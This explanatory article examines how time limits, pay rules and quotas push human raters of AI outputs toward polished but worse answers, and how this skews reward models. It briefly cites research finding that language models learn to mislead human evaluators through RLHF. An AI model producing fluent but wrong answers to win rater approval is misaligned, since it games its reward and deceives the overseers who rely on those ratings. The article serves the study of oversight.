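# How time pressure on human overseers biases feedback towards legible but worse AI outputs

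## What is human feedback, and what counts as a legible but worse output?

Human feedback is any judgement by a person that developers use to train, test or control an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It may be a choice between two chatbot answers, a score out of ten, a click on a thumbs-up button or a decision to accept code that an AI agent has written. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and agents, depend on such judgements because they can't write a formula for much of what they want from a model. A computer can check whether a sum is right, but it is much harder to tell whether an explanation is clear without asking someone.

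These judgements come from raters and reviewers. Raters score or compare outputs, whether for pay, for an evaluation or as ordinary users of a product. Reviewers check a piece of AI work before anyone relies on it. Both are overseers, because their judgements determine what an AI system is rewarded for or allowed to do. Both usually work within a time budget, which is the time they have for one item. A timer, a quota, pay per item or a waiting queue may set that budget. Developers could reduce random errors from a short time budget by averaging more judgements, but averaging would not remove any bias towards outputs that look good on a quick check and turn out worse on a full one.

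### From a choice to a reward

The best-known use of human feedback in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert illustrates the data it uses with two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater picks the first, and both answers and the choice become one entry in a preference dataset.

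Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts such choices. It gives every answer a single number, its score r, and turns two scores into a probability with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. To fit the scores, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset. This penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one, so fitting pushes the scores towards the order the raters gave.

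In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a deduction for straying too far from the model's starting point. The score stands in for a human rater's judgement, so no person needs to read these answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the score represents "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, not ground truth, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

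Paid comparisons are only one source of such data. Lambert's *Lecture 8* also shows ChatGPT giving its users two answers side by side, the public website Chatbot Arena (now Arena) asking visitors to vote between two models, and demonstration sites with only an up or down button. Arena's votes feed a leaderboard, so they influence developers even when nobody trains on them. The French government also runs a voting site, compar:IA. For mathematics or code, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic test, and RLHF matters most where no such test exists. But people still judge a model's work when it is put to use, such as when a reviewer accepts or sends back a program change or contract drafted by an agent.

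### Surface, depth and the difference between legible and checkable

An output's surface quality consists of the properties visible at a glance: fluency, format, length, a confident tone and success on an easy test. Depth quality takes time to check and includes correctness, completeness and behaviour in rare cases. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap in training. According to the paper, developers want judgments from experts who have no time limit, often several working together, but they typically collect judgments from individuals whose time is limited. The model then trains on an automatic imitation of those individual judgments.

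A polished answer can be worse than a rough one. In an invented example, someone asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth and gets two answers. The first is "On average, sunlight reaches us in 11 minutes and 42 seconds, a value that a 2019 European survey confirmed to within a hundredth of a second." It is smooth and exact, but both the figure and the survey are made up. The second is "About 8 minutes. 150 million km divided by 300,000 km per second is 500 seconds." It is correct, though it reads like a quick calculation.

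The answer with the false figure is legible, meaning that it looks good on a quick check. The plain answer is checkable, meaning that a person who makes the effort can follow the division and find any mistake. The two properties are easy to confuse because good work often has both, as when a tidy report links to real sources. But a citation makes an answer look authoritative at a glance even if nobody can trace it, and a reader finds that out only by trying to trace it. A checkable answer can also be wrong. The plain answer would have been just as checkable if the division had used the wrong speed.

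Surface features influence people's ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot responses in late 2023. In a survey beforehand, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average. Yet their ratings of the responses were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey had not mentioned, as to text measures of the qualities it had asked about. Crude text measures may explain part of this gap, since people who valued a quality did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores captured many kinds of error but under-represented factual mistakes, and that an assertive tone distorted how people marked errors.

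The surface features that people prefer depend on the task. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that longer and more confident answers may get more votes than others of similar information quality. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred brevity instead. They showed 126 users pairs of AI-written plans for solving maths and trivia questions, asked which plan would help more, and then had users work through plans assigned at random. The users' preferences predicted which plan actually helped with less than 63% accuracy, little better than chance. Users favoured short plans and plans that echoed the question's wording, but neither feature predicted success. A legible output can therefore be long or short, provided that people quickly notice its appeal but not its faults.

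### Misses, false alarms and where a judge draws the line

An overseer who approves or rejects outputs can overlook a real fault (a miss) or report a fault where there is none (a false alarm). Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the senses, uses the rates of both errors to separate a judge's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells faulty items from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a fault the judge requires before calling an item faulty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this framework to the human oversight of AI.

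*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of faulty items the judge catches and F the share of sound items the judge wrongly rejects, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where d′ is sensitivity and c the criterion. A higher c means that the judge asks for more evidence before rejecting, and so approves more. Take an imaginary batch of 100 outputs, 30 of them faulty, and three reviewers.

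| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer with lower sensitivity | Reviewer with a higher criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, rejected | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Faulty, approved (misses) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Sound, rejected (false alarms) | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| Sound, approved | 63 | 53 | 68 |
| Correct verdicts | 87 | 71 | 86 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 0.95 | 2.16 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The careful reviewer catches 80% of the faults and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound outputs, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The other two reviewers each miss twice as many faults. One sees the difference between good and bad work less clearly, while the other sees it as well as before but has become readier to approve. Because they miss the same number of faults, we need their false alarms, the sound outputs they wrongly reject, to tell them apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) state in *Beyond detection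 rate* that a loss of sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, while a higher criterion lowers both.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The reviewer with the higher criterion gives 86 correct verdicts, against 87 for the other reviewer, but lets through twice as many faulty outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this objection to scoring AI overseers by accuracy alone, and an experiment with people supports it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 participants whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some participants also saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who worked without AI.

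A high criterion for rejecting outputs can be correct. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on the value of each outcome. If 70 of every 100 outputs are sound, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is at least 2.3 (70/30) times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold drops to 0.23, and a good reviewer rejects on slight suspicion.

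The term "false positive" changes meaning between fields. In radiology, a "positive" is a finding of an abnormality, so an overlooked tumour is a false negative, which is what *Neurocognitive Mechanism of Perceptual Errors in Radiologists* calls failures of detection. For Wen and colleagues, a "positive" is a verdict that an output is correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that a person approves. Both errors are overlooked faults, and "miss" is an unambiguous term for them in either field.

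### What less time could do

Time pressure could impair an overseer's judgement in three ways, separately or together. It may add only noise, so that verdicts vary more around the same underlying ranking. It may shift the approval threshold, so that the overseer approves more, or rejects more, at any given level of evidence. Or it may change which qualities count, because an overseer can see surface quality at once but needs time to assess depth quality.

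The sunlight answers can show in numbers how noise differs from a change of weights. Suppose the fluent answer leads by one point of surface quality and the plain answer leads by two points of depth quality. A rater who gives both qualities full weight sees the plain answer ahead by one point and, by the Bradley-Terry formula, picks it 73% of the time. Noise amounts to shrinking both weights equally. At half weight, the plain answer leads by half a point and is still picked 62% of the time, so enough ratings recover the right order. But if surface quality keeps its full weight and the weight of depth quality falls to a quarter, the plain answer trails by half a point and is picked only 38% of the time. More ratings of this kind would reinforce the wrong order in a reward model.

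A shift in criterion matters mainly for approvals and thumbs-up buttons, because a rater comparing two answers doesn't have to decide whether either is acceptable. A change in weights can affect every kind of feedback.

### Haste is not tiredness

Overseers who are short of time are often also tired, interrupted or new to the work, and any of these can raise error rates in a different way than time pressure does. People pressed for speed are thought to decide on less evidence, according to *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks*. Lack of sleep seems to make people take in evidence more slowly, at least on harder tasks. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, the rate of intake fell on the more demanding of the tasks and stayed low after three hours of recovery sleep. A tired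 rater with ten minutes may make as many mistakes as a rested one with thirty seconds, but a longer deadline would help only the rested one much.

Fatigue also builds up over a shift, regardless of the time spent on each case. The review *Errors in Radiology* reports a study of trainee radiologists on 12-hour night shifts in which 29% of errors fell in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly. This suggests tiredness, but the trainees may also have rushed to clear the list before the shift ended, and hourly error counts are not enough to separate the two explanations.

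*Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* gives an average of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians, but its three experiments found no effect on diagnosis. In emergency departments, time pressure occurs alongside interruptions and competing tasks, and the studies reviewed in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* did not consistently measure the mental mechanisms involved. Lack of skill differs from both time pressure and interruptions. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion.

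Field records from busy hospitals or offices mix the effect of time pressure with other causes, even when the sample is large. To isolate the effect of time pressure, an experimenter has to give comparable people the same items and vary only the time allowed.

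## How much time do the people who rate AI outputs get?

Paid raters doing routine work have described limits of three to five minutes per item. Experts on better-paid projects may spend several hours on one, and users who vote on chatbot answers take as long as they like. Developers seldom publish how long their raters get, so most of these figures come from workers and a few internal documents that reached the press.

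### A few minutes for each answer

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes internal documents that gave deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws. The people checking them worked for outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. Six of them told Bloomberg that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown as Google raced to catch up with OpenAI.

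At 240 words a minute, a fairly typical reading speed for an adult, a rater comparing two 360-word answers under a three-minute limit would have time to read each one once but no time to check their claims.

Google also asked for only a light check. In its guidelines, it told raters to look for misleading content using "your current knowledge or quick web search", and said that they didn't need to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. One sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which Google treated as a minor error. It is therefore hard to blame time pressure alone for errors these raters missed, because a rater who followed the guidelines would have left many facts unchecked even with an extra half hour.

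Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, warned the US Congress in a letter that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg, and Accenture declined to discuss its work for clients. Google added that ratings do not directly change what its models produce, that it has other ways to improve accuracy, and that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. If so, Google was deliberately collecting some ratings of surface quality, which is harmless as long as nobody later treats them as ratings of overall quality.

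### What a survey of 160 workers found

Two years later, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity quantified such complaints. For their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, they surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

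Most of the respondents worked for vendors, the outside companies that supply raters to developers. Vendors often give a task an "average estimated time" (AET), which is how long they expect it to take. Sixty-nine percent of the respondents had to meet these times, and more than half of those felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. If everyone answered both questions, at least 56 people, or 35% of the sample, felt this way.

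We can't tell from this how common the problem is among raters in general. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members and shared it on social media and through worker networks, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The respondents included content writers and internet safety evaluators as well as people who rate AI answers. They reported a median of 29 paid hours a week, whereas much data work is casual. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a separate survey of more than 5,000 platform workers, about 73% of whom belonged to a group that often did the work only temporarily or sporadically. People who treat the work as a pastime may worry less about a time target than people who need the job.

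The finding also rests on what workers believed, since nobody compared their ratings with ratings of the same items by people who had more time. But workers are well placed to report their time limits, and the limits they described in interviews are close to the one in Google's documents.

| Work | Time for one item | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing an answer from Bard | As little as 3 minutes | Internal documents, in Alba |
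| Checking facts for a Google project | 5 minutes | A worker at the subcontractor Digitive, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Checking whether a YouTube video breaks the rules | 5 minutes of paid time, even if the video lasts 3 hours | A worker at the vendor Telus, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Reading, grading and commenting on an essay-length text | 5 minutes on average | A former worker at the platform Outlier, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
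| Trying to make an AI system misbehave | 2 hours | The same former Outlier worker |

The limit for the essay-length text was an average for the whole project, which may explain why it seemed so unreasonable. A five-minute average can be fair across a mix of short and long items but still leave far too little time for the long ones. If raters have to meet the average on every item, they check the longest answers most superficially, and those answers may also contain the most claims to verify.

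### How pay sets a time budget

A vendor can limit a rater's time through pay, even without a countdown on the screen. Suppose a vendor pays $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey, and expects an item to take five minutes. Five minutes of work is worth $1.25. The table shows what a rater would earn per hour under four pay rules if another item is always waiting.

| Pay rule | 2.5 minutes per item | 5 minutes per item | 10 minutes per item |
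|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, no limit | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Hourly pay for at most 5 minutes per item | $15 | $15 | $7.50 |
| $1.25 per item | $30 | $15 | $7.50 |
| $1.25 per item, nothing after 5 minutes | $30 | $15 | $0 |

A rater on plain hourly pay loses no money by spending ten minutes on a careful check. If paid time stops at five minutes, the same check halves the rater's hourly earnings, although rushing brings no extra money. A piece rate, which is a fixed payment per item, rewards speed, so raters have a reason to hurry even without a deadline. The harshest rule makes unfinished items expire, so a rater who runs slightly over loses all the pay for that item.

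The Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that spending ten minutes on a video with a five-minute allowance meant five minutes of unpaid work. The former Outlier worker said that on some projects a task expired after an hour and the worker lost that hour's pay. In the two-hour task, testers had to keep trying until the AI system misbehaved, and they earned nothing if it didn't. A tester paid this way has good reason to try the easiest attacks first, even if a slower search might expose a more serious fault.

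In *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026), a semi-retired former government employee recalls similar timers in his AI training work, which included reviewing AI outputs. If he ran over the expected time, the software could pass the task to someone else. He had previously told his staff to check their work two or three times, and he called time limits on work that needs accuracy a "crazy reverse incentive". This is one person's account on a personal blog, but its description of the timers matches the interviews.

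Piece rates have a longer history on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people did small online tasks for a set price each. Krista Pawloski, who started working there in 2008, writes about its closure in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times. She told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that good tasks went quickly and that looking for them was unpaid. This puts pressure on workers to do tasks faster, since they have to make up the income lost while searching.

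Waiting for work can also weaken the reward for speed. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. If the queue is empty, a rater gains nothing from having finished the last task early, and one paid simply by the hour would earn more by working slowly.

### Quotas, quality checks and skipped tasks

Quotas and targets can hurry even raters who are paid by the hour, because they fear losing their jobs. A Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. Another said raters could not tell whether they were ahead of or behind their colleagues. Under those conditions, some will work faster than the target requires, to be safe.

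Vendors also measure quality, which should push raters to slow down. Telus scored one worker every week on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy. But 86% of survey respondents found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. A rater who can see the timer but not how the vendor scores quality has a clearer reason to be quick than to be careful. Quality checks also help only if they test for the faults that hurried raters miss. If the vendor's reference answers were rushed too, a rater can score well by making the same mistakes.

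Raters can sometimes avoid a rushed verdict by skipping a task or escalating it. More than 60% told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they did this at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. This may protect accuracy if the task reaches someone with more time, but a task that returns to the queue will end up with whoever is most willing to guess. In late 2024, Google restricted this option for specialised AI answers. It had encouraged raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but then asked them to rate the parts they understood.

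### Expert projects and unpaid votes

At the other end of the market, developers pay for specialists. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Actual earnings may differ, and the rates don't show how much time is allowed per item. But they vary so much that it would be misleading to describe one typical rater.

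Some expert tasks allow far more time than routine rating. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer who goes by Katya. At Mercor, a company that sells training data, she and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

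Most of those hours went into defining a good answer rather than choosing between two finished ones. Developers want such lists of criteria for work that has no automatic test, such as financial analysis or advertising. A list written without hurry could bring depth quality into many later ratings, but only for the faults its writer thought of. Whoever applies it to a new answer still needs time to check each point.

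Better pay doesn't remove every source of pressure either. Mercor's client cancelled Katya's project within days of her starting. When Mercor offered her another, rating chatbot conversations, she joined at short notice on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep, because she had learned that the work could disappear without warning. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the same insecurity among specialists earning $150 an hour or more. An hourly wage may mean they don't have to rush each item, but it also gives them a reason to work long hours while a project lasts, and tired raters make mistakes.

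Users who vote on AI outputs have no deadline. A visitor to a comparison site such as Arena or compar:IA, or a ChatGPT user who sees two answers side by side, can read for half an hour or click at once. They aren't paid to spend an afternoon checking citations, and nobody will reject their votes for carelessness, so only their own patience limits how long they read. The number of votes on a leaderboard doesn't show how long that was. Users may judge well when they know the subject, but many ask a question because they don't know the answer, and those users would need the most time to find a fault.

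### Raters who hand the job to AI

A thorough rating takes several steps. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes, based on internal documents, a task that OpenAI gives to hundreds of contractors. They read a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. A chatbot can produce the summary, scores and critique in seconds, which makes it a tempting shortcut.

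In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

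Raters could plausibly be using AI because they are rushed, but there is little evidence of this. The contractor who shared a termination letter with Cox spoke of needing "a little boost" and of feeling no joy in the work, which fits boredom or tiredness at least as well as a tight deadline. Speed comes up in the article mainly because the people who review contractors' work treat very quick completion as one sign of AI use. That gives raters a reason not to finish too early, but they could still get a verdict from a chatbot and wait before submitting it.

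Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices add noise, while sabotage pushes the ratings in the wrong direction even when the better answer is obvious at a glance. A developer's quick ratings may therefore include ratings made by chatbots and careless clicks, as well as honest but hurried judgements.

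## Why would haste bias a judgement instead of only making it noisier?

A rater who gives a brief check only as much weight as it deserves will judge an output mostly by its surface quality. This is a sensible way to use the time available, but the rater can still pick the worse of two outputs nine times out of ten.

The sunlight example assumed that haste reduces the weight of depth quality more than that of surface quality. In a small model, this difference follows from the time budget. The model's numbers are invented for illustration, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.

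### A model of a rater with little time

Let the true value of an output be S + D, where S is its surface quality and D its depth quality. The rater sees S at once and without error. To learn D, the rater has to check, and after t minutes the check gives a reading x, which is D plus a random error with variance σ²/t. Variance measures spread, and here twice the time means half the variance. Before the check, the rater knows only that depth quality averages 0 and varies from one output to the next with variance τ². If depth and error both follow bell curves, the best estimate of D is the reading multiplied by a weight w:

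$$\hat{D} = w\,x, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/t} = \frac{t}{t+k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The weight is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences in depth rather than from error. A surprising result from a one-minute check is more likely to be a mistake than the same result from an hour's work, so a sensible rater changes their judgement less in response to it. The constant k is the checking time at which the reading gets half weight, and it is larger for outputs that are harder to check. If k is five minutes, the reading gets a weight of 17% after one minute and 90% after 45, while surface quality keeps its full weight throughout.

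Now take two outputs. A is polished but empty, with S = 1 and D = 0. B is plain but sound, with S = 0 and D = 2, so B is better by one point. Set τ² = 1 and k = 5 minutes, which makes σ² = 5. On average, the rater's estimate for B leads the estimate for A by 2w − 1, and random error spreads that lead with a standard deviation of w√(2σ²/t). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that the rater picks B:

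$$P(B) = \Phi\!\left(\left(1-\frac{k}{t}\right)\sqrt{\frac{t}{2\sigma^2}}\,\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The last column of the table shows a different rater, who takes every reading at face value (w = 1) and for whom haste therefore adds only noise.

| Time for the check | Weight on the check | Average estimated lead of B | Weighting rater picks B | Merely noisy rater picks B |
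|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17% | −0.67 | 10% | 62% |
| 3 minutes | 38% | −0.25 | 36% | 71% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 0 | 50% | 76% |
| 15 minutes | 75% | +0.50 | 79% | 89% |
| 45 minutes | 90% | +0.80 | 97% | 98% |

The noisy rater picks B at least 50% of the time, however short the review, because the errors are as likely to favour B as A, but the weighting rater can fall far below 50%. At one minute, the weighting rater counts B's two points of depth as a third of a point, which is too little to offset A's full point of polish.

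The weighting rater is sensible, even though the noisy rater does better in every row. A and B were chosen because their appearances mislead. Across all pairs in which one output leads by a point on the surface and depth varies as the rater expects, the polished output is better 76% of the time. With one minute each, the weighting rater picks the better output in 77% of these pairs and the noisy rater in 66%. The weighting rater therefore makes fewer mistakes, but 92% of them favour the polished output, compared with 28% of the noisy rater's.

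Raters need more time to judge closer pairs correctly. If the worse output leads by s on the surface and the better one leads by d in depth, the rater becomes more likely to be right than wrong after k·s/(d − s) minutes. That is five minutes for A and B, but it would be 20 minutes if B's lead in depth were 1.25 instead of 2.

The bias can appear even if raters don't do this arithmetic. Suppose they follow a simpler rule and choose the more polished output unless they find something wrong with it. Suppose also that A, the more polished output, contains a false figure that takes five minutes to find on average and is equally likely to be found at any moment. With one minute, 18% of raters find it and 82% choose A. With 15 minutes, 95% find it.

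### Why a majority vote makes the wrong choice more certain

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if they vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. The table gives the chance that a majority picks B when every rater has one minute.

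| Number of raters | Weighting raters elect B | Merely noisy raters elect B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 62% |
| 3 | 3% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 72% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 80% |

Averaging scores works no better than counting votes. As more one-minute raters score the two outputs, the average for A approaches 1 and the average for B approaches 0.33, although their true values are 1 and 2. Extra raters cancel the random errors in the readings, but every rater applies the same discount to depth, so the average keeps it. A few careful raters would not change the result of the vote either. If some raters had 45 minutes and the rest had one, the careful group would have to make up about 46% of a large pool of raters before B could win.

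Agreement between raters is also a misleading sign of rating quality here. Two raters with one minute each agree on this pair 82% of the time, while two with 15 minutes each agree 67% of the time. A developer who picked raters for consistency would keep the hurried group, and a reward model trained on that group's choices would learn to score A above B.

The voting table assumes that raters' errors are independent. Real raters read the same guidelines and often hold the same false beliefs, so voting would improve even the noisy group's accuracy less than the last column suggests.

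### What a deadline does to the evidence a person gathers

Psychologists have a more detailed account of hurried choices. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option over the other builds up from moment to moment, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. The average rate of build-up is the drift, v, which is larger when one option is clearly better. The threshold, a, represents how much evidence the person wants. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which uses the model to learn people's preferences from their choices and response times, gives the chance of choosing the option that the evidence favours:

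$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2av in place of the difference between two scores. With a drift of 1, a threshold of 1 gives the favoured option 88% of the choices. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces that share to 73% and cuts the average decision time by 70%.

Whitaker and Cox's *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy* summarises research which found that time pressure lowers this threshold. But in the formula above, a lower threshold moves the probability towards 50% and never below it, so it adds noise that more ratings would cancel.

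The prediction changes if some evidence arrives later than the rest. Suppose that surface quality adds one unit of evidence for A every minute from the start, and that depth quality adds two units a minute for B after minute two. Ignoring random fluctuations, A's lead climbs to two units, then shrinks, and B is ahead after minute four. A person with a threshold of three units picks B at minute seven. If a deadline lowers the threshold to one unit, the same person picks A after one minute, before any evidence about depth has come in, even though they care about depth just as much.

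Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues looked for such a delay in choices between foods, where taste is the immediate attribute and health the abstract one (*Dietary self-control is related to the speed*, 2015). Twenty-eight hungry students rated 160 foods for taste and healthfulness, then chose one food from each of 280 pairs. In most trials, they chose by moving a mouse cursor from the bottom of the screen to the food they wanted. The researchers recorded the cursor's path and calculated how strongly its direction at each point depended on the difference in taste and on the difference in healthfulness.

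Taste began to influence the cursor's path about 195 milliseconds before health did, in choices that took 1.8 seconds on average. For 32% of the students, health never had a reliable influence on the path. Students with a longer delay between the two gave health less weight in their final choices, and the length of the delay accounted for almost half of the variation between students in how much weight they gave health relative to taste. Health did not seem to make up for its later start by counting for more towards the end.

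Other experiments have also found that taste has its effect before health does. In *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference*, taste influenced the cursor after 899 milliseconds and health after 1,044. Sullivan and Scott Huettel also ran a study of 79 young adults, and Sullivan told Neuroscience News, in *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has a Hidden Advantage*, that the brain is slower to estimate how healthy a food is than how good it tastes.

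None of this directly shows what a deadline does, because Sullivan and colleagues told students to be quick but set no time limit. The effect of less time is a prediction from the model. A student who cares little about health might also appear to process it late, because a weak influence takes longer to stand out from noise. When the researchers corrected for this, the delay explained 13% of the differences in self-control instead of up to 39%, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

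The timescale also differs, since a rater with three minutes has ample time to use information that arrives a fifth of a second late. The food experiments are relevant because they support the idea that an attribute loses weight because it arrives late. The delay is far longer for AI outputs, where checking a single source can take minutes.

### Which information people drop when they hurry

In *The Harassed Decision Maker* (1974), Peter Wright argued that people under time pressure try to simplify decisions, and he found that they concentrate on negative information and neglect the positive. Svenson and colleagues found a similar effect when students chose between apartments that had been judged equally attractive. Time pressure changed the students' choices enough to reverse preferences, and the hurried group seemed to give too much weight to drawbacks on the most important attribute.

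Later experiments produced mixed evidence of the preference for negative information. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, review studies in which hurried people favoured positive information instead. They attribute the difference to people keeping whatever information matters most to the decision, which was sometimes negative and sometimes positive.

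A focus on drawbacks could either help or hurt a polished output. A hurried rater looking for reasons to reject will mark it down for an obvious slip. But if its faults are hard to spot, the same rater will notice clumsy wording in the plain output before finding a false figure in the polished one.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a report that preceded their 1988 article, asked whether people also change their method of choosing. They first simulated ten decision rules on a computer, counting each small step, such as reading a value or comparing two of them. The most thorough rule multiplied every attribute of every option by its importance and added up the results. A shortcut called elimination by aspects discarded every option that fell below a cut-off on the most important attribute, then did the same with the next attribute until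 one option was left. The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is the best possible choice and 0 is a random one. In one set of problems, when they allowed only 50 steps, the thorough rule's accuracy fell from 1 to about 0.2, while the shortcut's fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Under a tight limit, checking a little information about every option worked better than examining only some of the options in detail.

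The researchers then watched 16 students make 40 choices each. Every choice was between four gambles with prizes of up to $9.99, and the students had to open boxes on a screen to see the prizes and their probabilities. For half of the choices, they had only 15 seconds. Another ten students did the same task with a limit of 25 seconds.

| | 16 students, no limit | 16 students, 15 seconds | 10 students, no limit | 10 students, 25 seconds |
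|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Shift towards comparing one attribute at a time | – | Slight | – | None |

Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and switch to a simpler method only when the pressure is severe. The evidence for the last step is weak, because the shift at 15 seconds was small and of borderline statistical significance. The students also adapted well. Their accuracy score was 0.48 with the 15-second limit and 0.62 without it, but nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session. With 25 seconds, there was no overall loss.

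These results reflect well on hurried people, but the task differed from rating AI outputs. Every box took about half a second to read, so a student in a hurry could open the most important ones first. In an AI answer, correctness is often the most important attribute and also the slowest to check. A rater without enough time to check it has to judge by what is easy to see, even if they want to focus on what matters most.

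In the simulation, some shortcuts did reasonably well only when the choices included dominated options, meaning options that are no better than a rival on any attribute and worse on at least one. Without such options, rules such as taking the first acceptable option, or the one that wins on most attributes, did very poorly. A hurried rater can easily choose between two answers when one is both clumsier and less accurate. A and B are harder to compare because neither dominates the other.

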